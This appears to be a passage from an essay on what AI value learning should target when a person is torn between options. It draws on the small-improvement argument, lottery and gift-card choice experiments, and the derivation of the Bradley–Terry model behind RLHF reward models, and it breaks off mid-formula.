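# What value learning should target when a person is genuinely ambivalent

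## Ambivalence and the problem of choosing a target

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what a person values from that person's choices, answers or feedback, and then act on it. Values are difficult to write down by hand, and a machine does what its programmers specified, which may fit their intentions badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announces a technical report by Nate Soares that starts from this worry and discusses how a system could learn what to value instead. A system that imitates people can at best match them. Some researchers hope to go further with "ambitious" value learning, which *What is ambitious value learning?* describes as aiming at a numerical score for outcomes that captures what humans care about. A more capable system could then do better for people than they do for themselves.

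Inverse reinforcement learning infers from someone's behaviour a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fine-tuning chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers train the chatbot to score well on that model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that both methods assume a reward or utility function describes human preferences well. Inferring values from behaviour also requires that people act effectively to get what they want, an assumption that *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes explicit. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences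 as a stand-in.

A person torn between two options may have no preference for value learning methods to find. In that case, someone has to decide what the system should try to learn.

### Preferences, completeness and utility functions

A preference relation records how a person ranks options. The notation x ≽ y means that the person values x at least as much as y. If x ≽ y but not y ≽ x, the person strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y). If both hold, the person is indifferent between them (x ∼ y).

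Standard decision theory requires the preference relation to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for every pair of options, the person ranks one above the other or counts them as equal. It is transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z.

A utility function u gives each option a number so that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Any two numbers can be compared, so anyone whose preferences fit a utility function has complete preferences. Conversely, if a person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, some utility function fits them. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give the example of a gardener who judges vegetables by their taste, the number of meals they yield and their price. The usual model combines these three criteria into one number per vegetable. Cailloux and Destercke also note that John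 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave modern utility theory its axioms, expected the person being modelled to have "a clear intuition of preference" between any two prospects.

### Ana's choice

Ana lacks that clear intuition. She must choose between staying near her ailing father and taking a post abroad, and two of her values, care and vocation, bear on the decision. Staying scores 10 on care and 0 on vocation, and going scores the reverse. If she puts weight w on care and 1 − w on vocation, staying is worth 10w to her and going is worth 10(1 − w), so staying is worth more whenever w is above 0.5. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an agent's value system in this way, as several values combined according to their importance to that agent.

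Ana's weight varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.8 over many occasions, because some days she thinks mostly about her father's illness and other days about the career she trained for. Three fifths of that range is above 0.5, so she says "stay" on 60% of occasions and "go" on 40%. People don't actually keep such scores in their heads, but the numbers let us calculate exactly what a system would do under each way of learning from Ana.

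### Why an answer wavers

People who face the same choice repeatedly do not always choose the same way. Ana's wavering could have four different causes.

She might choose carelessly because she is tired, or click the wrong button. She might lack information, for instance about how fast her father's illness will progress. She might be indifferent, as most people are between two identical seats on a flight. She is genuinely ambivalent only in a fourth case, where she knows the facts and is paying attention, but her own values conflict.

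A system should respond differently to each cause. It can average out careless errors over many answers, look up a missing fact, and toss a coin if Ana is indifferent. None of these is an obviously correct response to a conflict between her values.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate conflict from ignorance. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* reports Donald Regan's view that a fully rational person in a hard case should conclude only that she is uncertain which option is better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with a case close to Ana's. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home with his elderly mother. Wang argues that even if the student could forecast exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare, his choice would still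 be hard, because the difficulty lies in how to weigh such different goods against each other. Someone could still insist that a correct weight exists and that the student does not know it. But learning more, the usual remedy for ignorance, would not help him, because no further fact about the war or his mother would reveal that weight.

### The small-improvement test

Indifference and conflict can look the same in a single answer. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. If the person is still undecided, the two options were not equal in value to her.

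Ronald de Sousa made the argument in 1974 using the example of a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. Everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the axioms she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She does not, and de Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Leonard Savage had hinted at the idea in 1954, and Duncan Luce had presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The legal career could be slightly improved without becoming better than the musical one. Raz called this possibility "the mark of incommensurability" (quoted in Rabinowicz, *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, 2009).

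Applied to Ana, the argument has three premises: she does not prefer staying to taking the original post, or the reverse; she prefers an improved post to the original; and she does not prefer the improved post to staying. If she were indifferent between staying and taking the original post, she would have to prefer the improved post to staying, because she prefers it to the original. That contradicts the third premise, so she is not indifferent. Since she also prefers neither option to the other, her preference is incomplete.

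Ana's answers show the same pattern when the post's vocation score rises from 10 to 10.2. Going is now worth 10.2(1 − w), so staying is worth more when w is above roughly 0.505, and Ana still says "stay" on 59% of occasions. Someone whose weight is always 0.5 values the two original options at 5 each and the improved post at 5.1, and so takes the improved post every time. For that person, the options are level only when the vocation score is exactly 10. Ana's answer varies between occasions for any score from about 4.3 to 40. She always says "stay" below that range and "go" above it.

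However, a weak response to a small improvement does not prove that a person is conflicted. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish a person who has several utility functions in mind from one who has a single utility function but struggles to tell close options apart, a condition called limited discernment here. Suppose a person with limited discernment always weights care at 0.518 but misjudges the worth of each option by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Under their formula for noisy choice, this person also says "stay" 60% of the time, and 57% of the time after the improvement. Asking the person to choose between the original post and the improved one helps distinguish limited discernment from conflict.

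| Person | "Stay" against the original post | "Stay" against the improved post | Improved post over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (weight varies from 0.3 to 0.8) | 60% | 59% | 100% |
| Indifferent (weight fixed at 0.5) | any share | 0% | 100% |
| Limited discernment (weight fixed at 0.518) | 60% | 57% | 53% |

Ana sees that the improved post is better than the original, however she weighs her values that day, while the person with limited discernment barely notices the difference. This check depends on that person's errors about the two versions being independent. Someone who misjudged both versions by the same amount would always choose the improved one, as Ana does, so these choices would no longer distinguish limited discernment from ambivalence.

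Raleigh makes a more basic objection, that the argument works equally well in reverse. The argument uses transitivity to get from "indifferent between staying and the post" to "must prefer the improved post to staying". A defender of completeness can accept the same three premises, infer that Ana is indifferent, and reject transitivity instead. This is logically correct, so the test alone cannot refute completeness. But a designer still has a problem, because a utility function needs both completeness and transitivity, so a person who makes Ana's three judgments has no utility function whichever one is rejected. Ana's case also gives a reason to keep transitivity, because at any one weight she ranks all the options without a cycle. She wavers because different weights give different rankings. There is a further dispute about whether to describe the result as incomparability, vagueness in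 "better", or what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity.

### What a learner could aim at

The usual way of collecting preference data hides this ambivalence. Annotators who compare chatbot answers typically face a forced choice, meaning they must pick one of the options and cannot answer "undecided". Wang points out that a single recorded choice then fits at least three states of mind: the person preferred the option, picked it arbitrarily, or began without a preference and formed one by deliberating. Repeating the question does not solve the problem. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational to the learning system, because she may reverse her choice from one occasion to the next. In the model of human oversight that they build on, a system has less incentive to defer to a person when it is too certain of what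 she wants and treats her as irrational.

A designer who wants to learn from Ana could pick any of four targets:

- The modal answer is the one she gives most often, and for Ana it is "stay".
- Her choice probabilities are the long-run shares of her answers, 60% and 40%, and a system with this target tries to get the split itself right.
- Reflective endorsement is what she would affirm after specified further information, experience or deliberation, which might be either option.
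- An indeterminate preference is one for which there is no fact as to which option ranks higher, and a system could represent Ana's by keeping the whole range of weights from 0.3 to 0.8.

All four concern Ana alone. If she wanted to stay and her brother wanted her to go, there would be a different problem, which is how to combine two people's preferences fairly. Solving it would not help here, because Ana would waver even if only her wishes counted.

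### Five tests of a well-defined target

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that talk of alignment means little unless somebody fixes a testable target in advance. Otherwise people can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He separates the normative problem of deciding what the target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what actions will lead to, and from the dynamic problem of a target that changes over time. He doubts that human values supply a unique, fixed target. The demand for a testable target is easier to examine with one person and one decision, and it breaks down into five tests.

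A target passes the test of existence if it exists for every choice the system will face. Failure is hard to notice because training on forced choices produces a score for staying and a score for going whether or not Ana has a preference, so the designer cannot tell from the scores whether she has one.

Uniqueness means that only one thing qualifies as the target. Suppose any weight within Ana's range counted as her true one. A team that used 0.4 would build a system that favours the post, a team that used 0.7 would build one that favours staying, and both would have an equal claim to have aligned their system with her.

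The target should also be stable under irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question. Cailloux and Destercke include this stability in their definition of a preference, which is an attraction that lasts over a reasonable span of time and survives changes that leave the description of the options untouched. Without stability, whoever writes the question influences the answer, and a system that talks with Ana every day writes many questions. The target should still change when something relevant does, for example if her father recovers.

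Recoverability requires that the system can work out the target, at least approximately, from what it can observe or ask. Choices between options reveal only the order in which a utility function ranks them, as Benavoli and colleagues note, but that order is enough for choosing between sure outcomes. Other gaps in the evidence are serious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that prizes apples above oranges explains the purchases, but so does an absurd one that gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. A designer who cannot rule out the absurd function cannot check whether the system has learned the right thing.

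Finally, a target must guide action. Wang's example is a traveller torn between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. A method that only discards options worse on every count will keep both cities. That may represent the traveller's values accurately, but it does not choose between the two. Ana's case also has a deadline. If the offer lapses on Friday, a system that handles her correspondence has to accept, decline or ask her, and doing nothing amounts to declining.

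## What experiments show about wavering answers

Ana's 60% and 40% are invented, but economists have measured how often real people change their answers. They have mostly used lotteries with small cash prizes, because an experimenter can repeat a lottery exactly and pay people according to their choices. A changed answer can come from a conflict of values, but it can also come from carelessness, missing information or indifference, and no single experiment rules out all three of these.

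### The same question three times in a row

Someone who answers a question differently an hour later may be in a different mood or may have forgotten her first answer. To rule out these explanations, the economists Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked some questions three times in a row and told people beforehand that the questions would be repeated.

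The 80 participants were undergraduates in Los Angeles who chose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery paid a number of tokens that depended on the roll of a four-sided die, at 20 tokens to the dollar. In the first part of the session, each pair came up several times with other questions in between, and nobody had told the participants to expect repeats. Later, seven of the ten pairs came up three times in a row. Only one randomly drawn round counted for payment, so nobody could collect winnings from both lotteries by alternating between them.

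| Type of pair | Example (tokens paid on each face) | Changed an answer, repeats spaced out | Changed an answer, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery at least as good on every face | 103, 103, 103, 103 or 98, 98, 98, 98 | 6% | 0% |
| Easy | 85, 85, 85, 85 or 12, 14, 16, 96 | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 38, 38, 38, 77 or 16, 16, 94, 94 | 90% | 70% |

Ninety percent of participants changed their answer on at least one pair when the repeats were spaced out, and 71% did when the repeats came in a row. On any single hard pair, between a third and a half of participants changed their answer.

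Carelessness does not explain this pattern, because careless people would also have changed their answers on the easy pairs. Participants took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard pair the first time and 2 seconds for each immediate repeat. Two seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so their answers evidently did not change because they had thought the question through again.

Limited discernment also explains the results poorly. In one pair, the better lottery was worth only half a token more on average, less than three cents, yet 94% of participants never changed their answer. Someone who judged each lottery's worth separately and with error would often have confused the two. However, this pair was unusually easy to compare because the better lottery paid at least as much on every face of the die. Among the hard pairs, participants did not reliably waver more when the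 gap in expected payoff was smaller.

There is also evidence against indifference. In one round for each pair, participants could pay one token to have the computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since picking either lottery is free. At the end of the session, Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants why they had varied their answers. Two coders agreed on how to classify 52 of the people who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Of these, 41 had done it on purpose, six had changed their minds and one was indifferent.

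Ana, as described so far, would behave like the roughly 23% of participants who varied their answers only when the repeats were spaced out. Her weight on care shifts from one day to another, so she would give the same answer each time if asked three times within a minute. Another 61% varied their answers whether the repeats were close together or spaced out, which suggests that they had both considerations in mind at once and split their answers between them.

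The experiment leaves two gaps. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a person's tastes could in principle fluctuate even between consecutive questions, which would produce the same data. Someone can also vary her answers on purpose without being conflicted. About 70% of the people who deliberately varied their answers mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries. One participant explained that "some options were not clearly better", which sounds like ambivalence. Another hoped to "increase my chances of getting more tokens", which sounds more like a mistaken belief about how gambling works.

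The behaviour also appears in other groups and at higher stakes. Agranov and Ortoleva gave 26 students at the California Institute of Technology one of the hard pairs with prizes ten times as large, and half changed their answer within three consecutive rounds, compared with 45% in the main experiment. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, an overview of the research by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), describes field evidence from German university admissions. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and the admissions office used only one, drawn at random. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14% of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other, although they had no strategic reason to. In the same researchers' laboratory experiment, 28% of people gave different answers when they faced the same choice twice.

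### How large an improvement settles the choice

If a person is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to one of them should be enough to settle the choice. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) measured how large an improvement people need. They analysed the choices of 148 undergraduates who worked down a list of questions. Each question paired the same lottery, which paid $20 or nothing with equal chances, with a sure payment that rose from nothing to $20 down the list. Participants answered each question with a number from 0 to 10 that set their odds of receiving one or the other. Choosing either end of the scale guaranteed one option, and choosing any number in between left the outcome to chance.

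Someone who is indifferent at only one amount has a reason to use the middle of the scale in at most one row. But 72% of participants used it in several rows, and on average their range ran from a sure payment of $5.30 to one of $11.90, more than twice as much. Ana's answer likewise varies over a wide range of vocation scores. Even when Agranov and Ortoleva counted only rows where a participant gave each option at least a 40% chance, 53% had a range, which ran on average from $8.30 to $10.90. Only 21% of participants had no range in any of the three lists they completed.

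The same people also completed an ordinary list that forced them to choose in every row. Among those who had a range and switched only once from the lottery to the cash, 82% switched at an amount inside their range. Someone who saw only the forced choices would record a single price for the lottery, accurate to within a dollar or so, and would not know that the person had been undecided across several dollars.

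Incomplete preferences would explain these ranges, but so would an unusual kind of complete preferences, in which a person ranks a gamble between two options above either option alone. Agranov and Ortoleva say their data fit both explanations. Fear of regret may also explain the ranges, since someone who leaves the decision to chance may feel less responsible for a bad result.

The format of the question also matters. A scale from 0 to 10 encourages people to use the middle. In an experiment by Permana that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, participants could answer "I am not sure what to choose" and receive one of the options at random, and they did so less than 10% of the time. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered a sure €7.50 against lotteries with a prize of €15 and varying odds. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent", and a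 random device then chose for them. Only 10% of the 40 people in the analysis ticked it more than once. On similar questions about cash and lotteries, most people showed ranges under one format and very few did under another, so the share of people who randomise is a poor measure of how many are conflicted.

### Unknown odds

Cettolin and Riedl used the sure payment as a comparison case, but they mainly studied how people choose when they do not know the odds. In each of 21 rows, participants chose between drawing from an urn with a stated mix of red and black balls and drawing from a second urn whose mix nobody in the room knew. A ball of the winning colour paid €15. Across the rows, the stated mix ranged from all red to all black. Anyone who settled on a best guess about the second urn would be indifferent in one row at most, but 48% of the 35 participants in the analysis ticked "I am indifferent"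 at least twice. When the researchers raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20 with new participants, those ticks shifted towards rows where the known urn offered better odds. We would expect this of people who have a range of guesses in mind and cannot rank the urns when the guesses disagree.

A person might also tick the middle option because she likes leaving things to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) separated the two explanations in a follow-up experiment, reported in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, among people who had shown the pattern. About half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly half of all participants had shown the pattern, so about a quarter of all participants clearly behaved as if their preferences were incomplete.

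Unlike Ana's ambivalence, these participants' incomplete preferences came from a lack of information. They could not rank the urns because they did not know what was in the second one, and looking inside would have settled the question. A value learning system could respond by finding out what was in it.

### Letting people say that they do not know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to find out whether people fail to rank options because they are unsure of the facts or of their own tastes. Their 639 online participants compared gambles that paid one sum if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and another sum if it was not. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, ranked the two exactly the same, or did not know how they ranked them.

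The payment scheme worked much like a value learner. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their answers, then used the estimate to pick a gamble for them from a pair they had never seen. It ignored every pair marked "don't know", so participants had a reason to mark the pairs they did not want it to rely on.

About 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but participants overall gave that answer in only about 3% of comparisons. They seem to have understood the difference between not knowing and indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". People also tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say "don't know" when the payoffs were far apart, for instance when one gamble was lopsided and the other balanced. Conflict would produce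 this pattern, since choosing between very different options means giving up a lot of one thing to get a lot of another.

Uncertainty about the facts explained little. Of the participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti also replaced the dictionary with a draw of cards at stated odds for new participants, and 37% gave that answer. These people lacked a settled view of how much risk to accept for a larger prize. Their difficulty is a small-scale version of Ana's, because no further fact about the gambles would settle how to weigh the risk against the prize.

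Each participant also made the same comparisons in a forced-choice version. Forced answers broke transitivity 4.0% of the time, against 1.7% for the strict preferences that people stated when they were free to decline. Including violations that involve answers of "exactly the same" raises the second figure to 3.3%. When people stated a strict preference in the free version, they chose the other gamble in the forced version 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that such reversals reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of. If so, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences.

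That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The average participant stated about 45 strict preferences, and someone who reversed each with a probability of 14% through inattention would have about a one in a thousand chance of reversing none. Almost everyone would therefore be counted as having incomplete preferences even if nobody had them. Nielsen and Rigotti's better argument is that people reversed more often on the pairs where others more often said "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment. But people also make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and may be readier to say "don't know" there. The researchers accept that they cannot distinguish incompleteness from random variation in choice.

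### Paying to put off a decision

People can also show that they are undecided by postponing a choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which students saw menus of two to five headsets that were awkward to compare. For instance, a well-known brand might offer a basic model and an obscure brand a wireless one. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if that menu later counted. Nielsen and Rigotti, who discuss an earlier version of this work, report that 35% of people deferred.

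The students who were free to defer generally chose more consistently, when they did choose, than those who were forced to choose. Those who sometimes deferred also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire, and indecisive students in the forced group were more likely to contradict themselves. In the first experiment, students could try the headsets before making a final choice, so they might have deferred to learn more. The second experiment ruled out that explanation by offering no new information. Students might still have paid to avoid the effort of choosing, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

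In the experiments with gambles and headsets, people mostly had to name a single option, so indifference was hard to detect. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 273 people pick as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Some of them could also defer at a small cost. Gift cards involve no odds, so uncertainty about chances cannot make the choice hard. Gerasimou then checked which of three patterns best fit each person's choices. In the first, the person has complete preferences and picks every option that ties for best. In the second, the person has incomplete preferences and picks every option that no other option beats. In the third, the person also has incomplete preferences but chooses only when one option is at least as good as all the rest.

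In the latest figures for *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), released with the data, complete preferences best describe 33% of people and incomplete preferences 22%. None of the three patterns describes the remaining 45% well. Among the people the patterns do describe well, two in five have incomplete preferences, and nearly 80% were indifferent between at least two different options. Indifference is common when people are free to express it, so a designer should not assume that every undecided answer signals a conflict, since someone may simply like two gift cards equally.

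### Choices that affect other people

Lotteries and gift cards seldom involve anything people would call a value, but a few experiments come closer. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students to divide money among themselves and two strangers. They could give everyone $13, or take $17 and give one stranger $27 and the other $1. The second division has a larger total and gives the chooser more, but it is very unequal. Over three consecutive rounds, 42% of the students changed their answer, about the same share as on a hard pair of lotteries.

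In an experiment described in Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher compared choices that affect another person with choices that do not. Participants could keep €7.50 and leave the other person nothing, split the money so that each got €5, or decide by coin flip. About a third chose the coin flip. Only 6% did when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. The conflict between self-interest and fairness evidently made people much more willing to randomise.

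The third who chose the coin were not necessarily torn. A coin flip gives the other person an even chance of €5, which is a compromise between sharing and keeping everything. Someone could settle on that compromise as the best of the three options and have no conflict left. For a system that learns from such choices, it matters whether a person wants a fair lottery or is stuck, because only a person who wants the lottery has told it what to do.

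Laboratory experiments rarely study decisions as large as Ana's. Steven Levitt ran a field experiment in which people facing difficult life decisions could flip a coin, and Agranov and Ortoleva report that participants tended to do what the coin indicated. People with a settled preference would have had little reason to follow the coin. But Levitt's participants volunteered because they found their decisions hard, so their behaviour does not show how many people lack a settled preference.

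### How much could be noise

The drift-diffusion model is a well-tested psychological account of wavering that does not require any conflict between values. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until one is far enough ahead, and then chooses it. Her ranking of the options never changes, but when they are close in value, she takes longer and errs more often. As the model predicts, Gerasimou found that people who took longer over the gift-card menus also chose less consistently. However, a person torn between two values would also answer slowly, so slow answers do not favour noise over conflict as the explanation.

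Nielsen and Rigotti's data give a rough measure of the noise. In a few of their pairs, one gamble paid more whatever happened. Nobody could be torn over such a pair, yet participants failed to state a preference for the better gamble 11% of the time. That is close to the 14% rate at which they reversed their stated preferences, so inattention could account for a large part of the reversals in that online sample. The students in Los Angeles were far more attentive. None chose the worse lottery when the repeats came in a row, so their wavering on the hard pairs is better evidence of something other than error.

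Some deliberate mixing is also a mistake. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice 20 times, with one of the 20 counting for payment. According to the overview by Agranov and Ortoleva, the experiment found "mixing types" who varied their answers in every kind of problem, including problems where mixing could only lower their chances. In another version, people made the choices one at a time and learned after each whether it was the one that counted. Mixing then fell markedly in the problems where it was plainly an error and persisted in the others. In early results from another experiment, the same people who like to randomise over gains dislike doing so over losses. This is harder to explain by conflict, because two losses can be as hard to compare as two gains, so a person who randomised because she was torn should do it in both cases.

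When people face the same menus repeatedly, their answers may also vary because they are gradually learning to choose as utility theory predicts, or because they were indifferent between some of the options from the start. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) examine both explanations in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*. Learning probably plays some part, since Costa-Gomes and colleagues found signs that students who had to choose every time became more consistent during the session, without any new information about the headsets. But learning cannot explain all the variation, because most of the students in Los Angeles were still varying their answers in the later part of their session. People's inclinations can also hold steady while their individual answers vary. Sopher and Narramore let people choose mixtures of two lotteries, and according to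 Agranov and Ortoleva's summary, most did so and kept to similar mixtures over time.

### How often wavering is conflict

Agranov and Ortoleva, who have done the most to show that people randomise on purpose, accept that preferences also change and people make mistakes. The experiments set some limits on how much each cause contributes, but do not give exact percentages.

The best evidence of conflict comes from experiments in which people could express indifference and had the facts they needed. With simple gambles at known odds, 37% of people said at least once that they could not rank a pair. With gift cards, incomplete preferences best described 22% of people. So between a fifth and two fifths of people show signs of genuine ambivalence even when the stakes are small and the choices simple. But people said they could not rank the pair in only about 3% of the comparisons between gambles.

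The share of wavering that comes from conflict is far less certain. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people said "don't know" in just under 3% of comparisons, and in about 13% they stated a strict preference in the free version but chose the other gamble in the forced one. Conflict accounts for about a sixth of these unsettled comparisons if only the "don't know" answers reflect it, and for all of them if every reversal does too. The upper end is implausible for that sample because people had a high error rate on the pairs with an obvious answer.

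Conflict is probably more common in decisions like Ana's. People said "don't know" more often about options that were far apart, and they randomised five times as often when fairness to someone else was at stake as when they were choosing for themselves. Even so, if Ana answers "stay" six times and "go" four times, a system has little basis for concluding that she is torn. It would learn more by letting her say she cannot rank the two and by checking whether a better offer changes her mind.

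## Random utility models and what choice frequencies reveal

When a system has only Ana's answers, 60% for staying and 40% for going, the usual way to interpret them is with a random utility model, which assumes that each choice maximises a utility function that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The reward models behind chatbots mostly use a simple version, which would score staying about 0.41 higher than going. That difference would be the same whether Ana had a slight settled preference or no settled preference, so it doesn't reliably measure the strength of her preference.

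### From wavering judgments to random utility

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, looked for a way to measure qualities that have no physical yardstick, such as the excellence of a sample of handwriting. People who compare the same two samples repeatedly do not always favour the same one. Thurstone inferred that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he measured the distance between two samples by the distance between those values. If S₁ and S₂ are the two values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions, and r is the correlation between them, then

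S₁ − S₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x is the share of judgments that favour the first sample, converted into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In the simplest case, where the two impressions fluctuate equally and independently, the distance is 1.41x standard deviations. A share of 60% gives x = 0.25, so staying would lie 0.36 standard deviations above going on Ana's scale. Thurstone's judges could not answer "equal", so these models have assumed forced choices from the beginning.

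Duncan Luce put a condition directly on the choice shares instead of modeling fluctuating impressions. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, every option has a positive strength. A consequence, which Decision Science News describes as the ratio rule, is that the probability of choosing an option equals its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. Under this rule, Ana's split means that staying is 1.5 times as strong as going.

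*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) gives the most general version. It needs only a probability for each possible ranking of the options, without strengths or bell curves. Each time the person makes a decision, she draws one ranking at random and takes the highest option available, as Turansick explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021). Ana fits this description because her weight on care on a given day determines how she ranks everything that day.

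The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a tool for forecasting choices such as how people will travel to work. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In his 1974 paper, he divided the utility of an option into two parts, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). One part, v, is the same for everyone who looks alike to the analyst. The other part, ε, covers everything the analyst cannot see. The person chooses the option with the highest total utility, U = v + ε.

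### From Gumbel noise to the Bradley–Terry formula

To get choice probabilities from U = v + ε, the analyst must assume a distribution for ε. McFadden's model draws ε independently for each option from the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). The choice probabilities then follow in four steps.

1. The probability density for option i having a total utility of exactly t is e^(−(t − vᵢ)) · exp(−e^(−(t − vᵢ))).
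2. Any other option j has a total below t with probability exp(−e^(−(t − vⱼ))).
3. Multiplying these together for all the options gives e^(vᵢ) · e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t) · Z), where Z is the sum of e^(vⱼ) over every option on offer, including i.
4. Option i can win at any value of t, so the last step is to integrate over t. Substituting z = e^(−t) leaves e^(vᵢ) times the integral of exp(−zZ) from zero to infinity, which is 1/Z.

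The probability of choosing option i is therefore e^(vᵢ)/Z. This is the logit formula and also Luce's ratio rule, with e^(vᵢ) as the strength of option i.

With only two options, the formula simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_stay − v_go)))

Rearranging shows that the log-odds of staying equal the difference between the two scores. Ana's odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the difference between her scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Only this difference affects the prediction, so scores of 0.41 and 0 give the same choice probabilities as scores of 100.41 and 100.

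In training from human feedback, the reward model supplies the scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) traces the standard methods, including direct preference optimisation, back to this formula. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Thurstone's normal curve and the Gumbel distribution give nearly the same results for pairs. Suppose a person picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts she will pick A over C 69.2% of the time, and Thurstone's simplest case predicts 69.4%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that some other noise distributions match the Gumbel predictions for pairs exactly. The Gumbel distribution is the only one that gives Luce's rule when people also choose among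 three options. A designer who collects only pairwise comparisons therefore cannot determine the shape of the noise, however many they collect.

### Error or shifting preferences

The equation U = v + ε does not specify what ε is. On the error reading, v is what the person really wants and ε is a mistake, so Ana slightly prefers to stay and answers wrongly 40% of the time. On the shifting-preference reading, her utility function changes from one occasion to the next. Each answer is then correct when she gives it, and v is a summary of her many preferences, not one of them.

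The founders of these models disagreed about what the randomness represents. According to the Royal Swedish Academy, the psychologists regarded individual choice as inherently random, whereas McFadden regarded it as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. He mostly wanted to predict how many people would choose each option, so much of his ε was variation between people. When such a model describes one person's repeated choices, that variation disappears, and ε has to represent something that changes within her. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone rejected the interpretation of randomness as error for his own law. There is no objective standard for excellent handwriting, for example, so he treated his proportions as shares of similar judgments, not correct ones.

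Choice frequencies cannot show whether a person's preference shifts or stays fixed, because any shifting preference can be redescribed as a fixed one plus error. Ana's weight on care varies evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. An analyst could say that her true weight is 0.55 and that she misjudges it by up to 0.25 in either direction. This predicts the same answers to every question. So does the claim that her true weight is 0.45 and that her errors run from −0.15 to +0.35. In that case going is better for her, and she is wrong 60% of the time. Assuming that errors average zero rules out the second account, but nothing in Ana's answers supports that assumption.

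The proof by Benavoli and colleagues that forced choices can make a conflicted person look irrational rests on the same ambiguity. In their model, she combines two utility functions using a random weight that stays close to a typical value t. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the advantage of one option over the other on each function, and let τ be the standard deviation of the weight. She picks that option with a probability of approximately

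Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

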